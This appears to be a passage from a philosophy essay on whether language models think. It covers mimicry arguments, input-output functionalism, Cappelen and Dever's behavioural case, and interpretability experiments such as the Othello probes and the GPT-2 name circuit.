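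This test is not decisive, because someone who learned the state capitals from a book knows them, even though they would have given different answers if the book had been different. The model differs from such a person in that its pretraining rewarded only the match, whereas a child who learns a word usually also connects it with the thing it names.

Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that a mimic may have the feature it seems to have. The easiest way to grow a monarch's wing pattern might be to produce a toxic chemical, and the easiest way to match human text might be to acquire internal states like ours. This becomes more likely as the receiver becomes harder to fool, and a mimic could fool a god-like receiver only by acquiring the feature itself. They add that a Blockhead could never evolve, because the obvious way for an organism to act reliably as if it had a long-term memory is to have one.

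### Why an input-output functionalist can agree

In 2023, Patrick Butlin and colleagues made the related point that AI systems can imitate human behaviour while working very differently. Someone can accept both this point and the mimicry argument while denying that thought has any internal requirement.

Pelczar treats behaviour as evidence of dispositions, and dispositions as evidence of cognition. Mimicry weakens the step from behaviour to dispositions. Suppose training has made a machine good at reproducing what people write about chess. It may discuss famous openings perfectly but talk nonsense about a position nobody has described. An input-output functionalist who learns how the machine was trained should therefore be less impressed by its remarks about openings, and has good reason to look inside it for signs of how it would respond to positions nobody has shown it.

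Schwitzgebel and Pober separate the question of what counts as evidence of consciousness from the question of what consciousness is. They reject the principle that we should apply the same tests to aliens and robots. But they find it highly plausible that if an alien and a robot were identical in everything that matters for consciousness, either both would be conscious or neither would. They claim that an entity's history affects what we are entitled to believe about its consciousness, but stay neutral on whether history affects consciousness itself. Pelczar counts them as mainstream functionalists about consciousness, but their argument doesn't rely on functionalism.

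*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues that doubting a perfect mimic's consciousness requires a metaphysical commitment, because the machine would pass every test that involves interacting with it. But doubts about a real machine can also rest on facts about how engineers trained it, which are ordinary evidence even though they lie outside the interaction.

The difficulty is more serious if we somehow know that the mimic is perfect. We would know how it would respond to every possible input, so we could learn nothing more about its input-output dispositions from its training or wiring. An input-output functionalist would then have no reason to doubt that it had beliefs. A mainstream functionalist might still doubt it, but would need a constitutive requirement to justify the doubt.

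### The case for looking inside

In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) argues that researchers can't establish that a language model is intelligent by studying only its inputs and outputs. The paper mainly criticizes a 2023 study by Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who gave GPT-4 novel tasks in mathematics, coding, law, psychology and other fields, and concluded that it could reasonably be viewed as an early and incomplete form of general intelligence.

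Many of the ideas behind their tests came from research on people and animals. Grzankowski objects that the tests used in that research depend on background knowledge. If a child correctly predicts where someone with a false belief will look for some cookies, we take this as a sign of thought partly because we know children's brains work much as adults' do. Evolutionary biology and brain studies provide similar but weaker support in the case of crows. We have no such support for a language model, which also differs from children and crows in having learned from massive amounts of internet text.

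Grzankowski also worries about mimicry, and illustrates it with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Asked for seven times two, Hans would tap a hoof fourteen times. Investigators eventually noticed that his success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans was responding to people's unintended cues.

The story shows that impressive behaviour can have a disappointing explanation. But as Grzankowski recognises, the investigators exposed Hans by observing more behaviour, testing him with and without blinkers and with questioners who didn't know the answers. Hans didn't have the dispositions of someone who can multiply, so an input-output functionalist can explain what was missing without mentioning his brain.

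In another of Grzankowski's examples, a bank tests two models for approving mortgages, and neither approves any Hispanic American applicants. One model represents ethnicity and uses it to make decisions. The other responds to a bizarre and financially irrelevant property that happens to coincide with ethnicity. Grzankowski thinks both models should be shut down but that only the first implements racism. An input-output functionalist can point out that the two models would differ in how they treat possible applicants who have only one of the two properties. Inspecting the models' internal structure would reveal this difference even if no such person ever applied.

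Grzankowski goes beyond questions of evidence and, drawing on the philosopher Fred Dretske, proposes that cognition requires a system to manipulate signals at least partly because of what they mean. Suppose an animal has an internal state that reliably accompanies fruit hanging overhead. If learning makes that state cause the animal to reach up, and does so because the state accompanies fruit, then the state represents fruit and its meaning helps explain the reaching. A thermostat's metal strip also bends reliably with the temperature, but it switches on the boiler only because an engineer arranged it to. Grzankowski thinks machine learning could give a system representations of its own, as learning does for the animal.

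Dretske's requirement is constitutive, and the objections to Microsoft's tests don't support it, because an input-output functionalist could accept them all and still reject his account. The account also requires more than the right internal organisation, because it matters how the system came to use its states. Swampman, the accidental duplicate of Davidson, would start with all of Davidson's wiring but no history of learning.

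### The case for judging by what systems do

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent with beliefs, desires and plans. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes their book as a broad defence of attributing mental states to language models, one that stays neutral about consciousness.

One argument that ChatGPT has a mind begins with simple observations. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that the answer is Paris. The argument then adds principles that connect one mental feature with another. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and anything that knows something also believes it. Answering is an action, actions come from intentions, and anything with intentions has goals. By these principles, if ChatGPT answers questions reliably, it has knowledge,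 beliefs, intentions and goals.

Cappelen and Dever say that they aren't functionalists and that their argument, which may sound like input-output functionalism, is an "argument from evidence, not an argument from metaphysics". They can allow that Blockhead responds like a person and has no mind. Similarly, if you find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, you conclude that Jones is the murderer, and pointing out that an innocent person could have been standing there doesn't weaken your conclusion. A sceptic about language models therefore has to identify a feature that Blockhead lacks, then show that a mind requires it and that language models lack it too.

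Their position shows that the constitutive and evidential claims are independent. Someone can hold that thinking requires a certain internal structure and still take good answers as strong evidence of that structure, while someone who holds that only input-output properties matter can still be cautious about what a machine's answers reveal. Pelczar takes roughly the latter position and doesn't think we can yet judge that existing language models are cognitive agents, though the arguments for input-output functionalism make it a possibility to take seriously.

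The comparison with Jones leaves out the fact that language models learned to match human text. If you knew that the room was a film set and that Jones was an actor, the knife would be very weak evidence. Knowing how language models learned similarly gives us a reason to take seriously the possibility that they produce the signs of thought without thinking.

Cappelen and Dever would answer that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind, and they put our accuracy at well over 99%. Even the early chatbot ELIZA didn't fool people for long. In one transcript, a vice-president who didn't know he was talking to a program replied "this is ridiculous" after it produced only four sentences.

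But nearly all of this record comes from people, animals and ordinary objects, which include few skilled mimics. A bird that has never been wrong about monarch butterflies may simply live where there are no viceroys, which look like monarchs. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) also holds that people's judgments about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions. We therefore can't infer how accurate we are with language models from our accuracy with people and refrigerators.

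Cappelen and Dever are more convincing when they criticise people who dismiss language models as "just" autocomplete. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but that doesn't make it worthless. Hussain, Mata and Wulff likewise argue in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (2025) that calling the models "just next-token predictors" doesn't by itself show that they lack cognition. This criticism doesn't affect the mimicry argument, which never concludes that language models don't think.

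### Can researchers find reasoning inside a model?

Cappelen and Dever doubt that looking inside a language model can reveal its mental states. They consider a puzzle that asks how many results are possible in a race between four people if exactly two tie. The answer is 36, because there are six ways to choose the pair and six ways to order the pair and the other two runners. When the language model Claude answers "36", they think we should conclude by default that it reasoned its way there, even if it shows no working.

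Suppose researchers then look inside Claude and find nothing that resembles the steps of this reasoning. Cappelen and Dever argue that Claude might still have reasoned, and they give an example from grammar. A speaker's brain might contain a part that applies the rules of grammar but is too slow for conversation, so the speaker would normally use quick shortcuts, which the slow part would occasionally correct. Cappelen and Dever say that such a speaker follows the rules, although a scientist who watched the brain during a conversation would find only the shortcuts. A linguist outside the speaker's head could even do the correcting.

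Finding something that looks like a step in reasoning is also not enough to show that a system is thinking. Researchers might produce an image that strongly activates a neuron in a network and decide that it looks like a dog's snout, but that interpretation is the researchers' own. Similarly, if a group of neurons in the shape of Argentina fired whenever you thought about Aristotle, it wouldn't follow that you were thinking about Argentina.

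These are good warnings about moving too quickly from a mechanism to a thought, but the mechanism is still relevant, even on Cappelen and Dever's own view. They mention memorising the answers in advance as a way to answer correctly without reasoning. If researchers found that Claude had stored "36" as the answer to that puzzle, that would be evidence that it hadn't reasoned.

### What experiments inside models can settle

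Grzankowski describes an experiment from 2022 in which Wang and colleagues found the mechanism behind one of a model's abilities. They studied GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 117 million adjustable numbers, and gave it unfinished sentences. One began with John and Mary going to the shops and broke off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model correctly continued with "Mary". By tracing information through the model and intervening on its parts, they identified a group of components that worked roughly as follows:

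1. Find all the names that have appeared: John, Mary, John.
2. Remove any name that appears more than once: John.
3. Output the name that remains: Mary.

Grzankowski concludes that this method is mechanical pattern matching, not linguistic competence. A competent speaker might use the facts that John is doing the giving and that people don't usually give things to themselves, but the method uses neither.

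An input-output functionalist can agree with the verdict for a different reason, which is that a system that relied only on this method would lack some of a competent speaker's dispositions. Given "John and Mary went to the shops, Mary paid, and John gave a bottle of milk to", a speaker would say "Mary", but the method would remove both names because each appears twice, leaving no name to output. Researchers could predict this failure from the mechanism before anyone tried the sentence.

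In another experiment that Grzankowski discusses, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on games of Othello. The network received only lists of moves, such as "E3", with no information about the board or the rules, and learned to predict legal moves. Li and colleagues then used *probes*, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity, and found activity that corresponded to the state of the board.

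This correspondence alone didn't show that the network used the information. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's activity partway through a calculation to match a board with one piece changed, and its predictions changed to suit the altered board. This is good evidence that the network wasn't merely looking up sequences of moves, because a stored list of moves would have no record of the board to alter. Grzankowski thinks that if the record also meets Dretske's standard, it is a real spark of intelligence. It remains unclear, though, exactly what the network represents, since it never encounters a board.

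The same research shows why a failed search proves little. Li and colleagues couldn't get their result with the simplest type of probe, which uses only linear combinations of the network's activity. They had looked for whether each piece was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later succeeded with the same type of probe by looking for whether each piece belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, which is what the network seemed to record. This supports Cappelen and Dever's warning that a mental process may be present even if researchers don't find it where they look.

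In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported an experiment in which altering an intermediate step inside a language model changed its answer. An example from Cappelen and Dever shows why this matters. From "If A, then B", "If B, then C" and "If C, then D", one can conclude "If A, then D". A model might reach this conclusion by first working out "If A, then C". Altering that step should then change the conclusion and any other answers that depend on it. If the model had instead stored each conclusion separately, there would be no such step to alter.

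A positive result would therefore be evidence that the model reached that answer in stages. It wouldn't show that the model reaches all its answers this way, since it could have memorised others. If further experiments showed that one mechanism produced a whole family of inferences, the model would meet the requirement that Davies proposed for inference.

These experiments still wouldn't show that Davies's requirement is correct. A supporter would say they had revealed that the model makes inferences. An opponent would say that the model's dispositions had already settled this, and that the experiments had revealed how it makes inferences. Both could accept every measurement, so more measurements of the same kind wouldn't settle their disagreement.

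Experiments could, however, help mainstream functionalists with a different part of their case. They claim that the laws of nature permit a system with a thinker's input-output properties but the wrong internal structure, and the lookup table is too large to be a convincing example. If researchers found a network that lacked some proposed structure but responded very much as people do over an enormous range of inputs, a complete match without that structure would be much more plausible. If every network that came close to human performance had the structure, a complete match without it would be less plausible. The requirement might then be correct but exclude no machine that could match a person.
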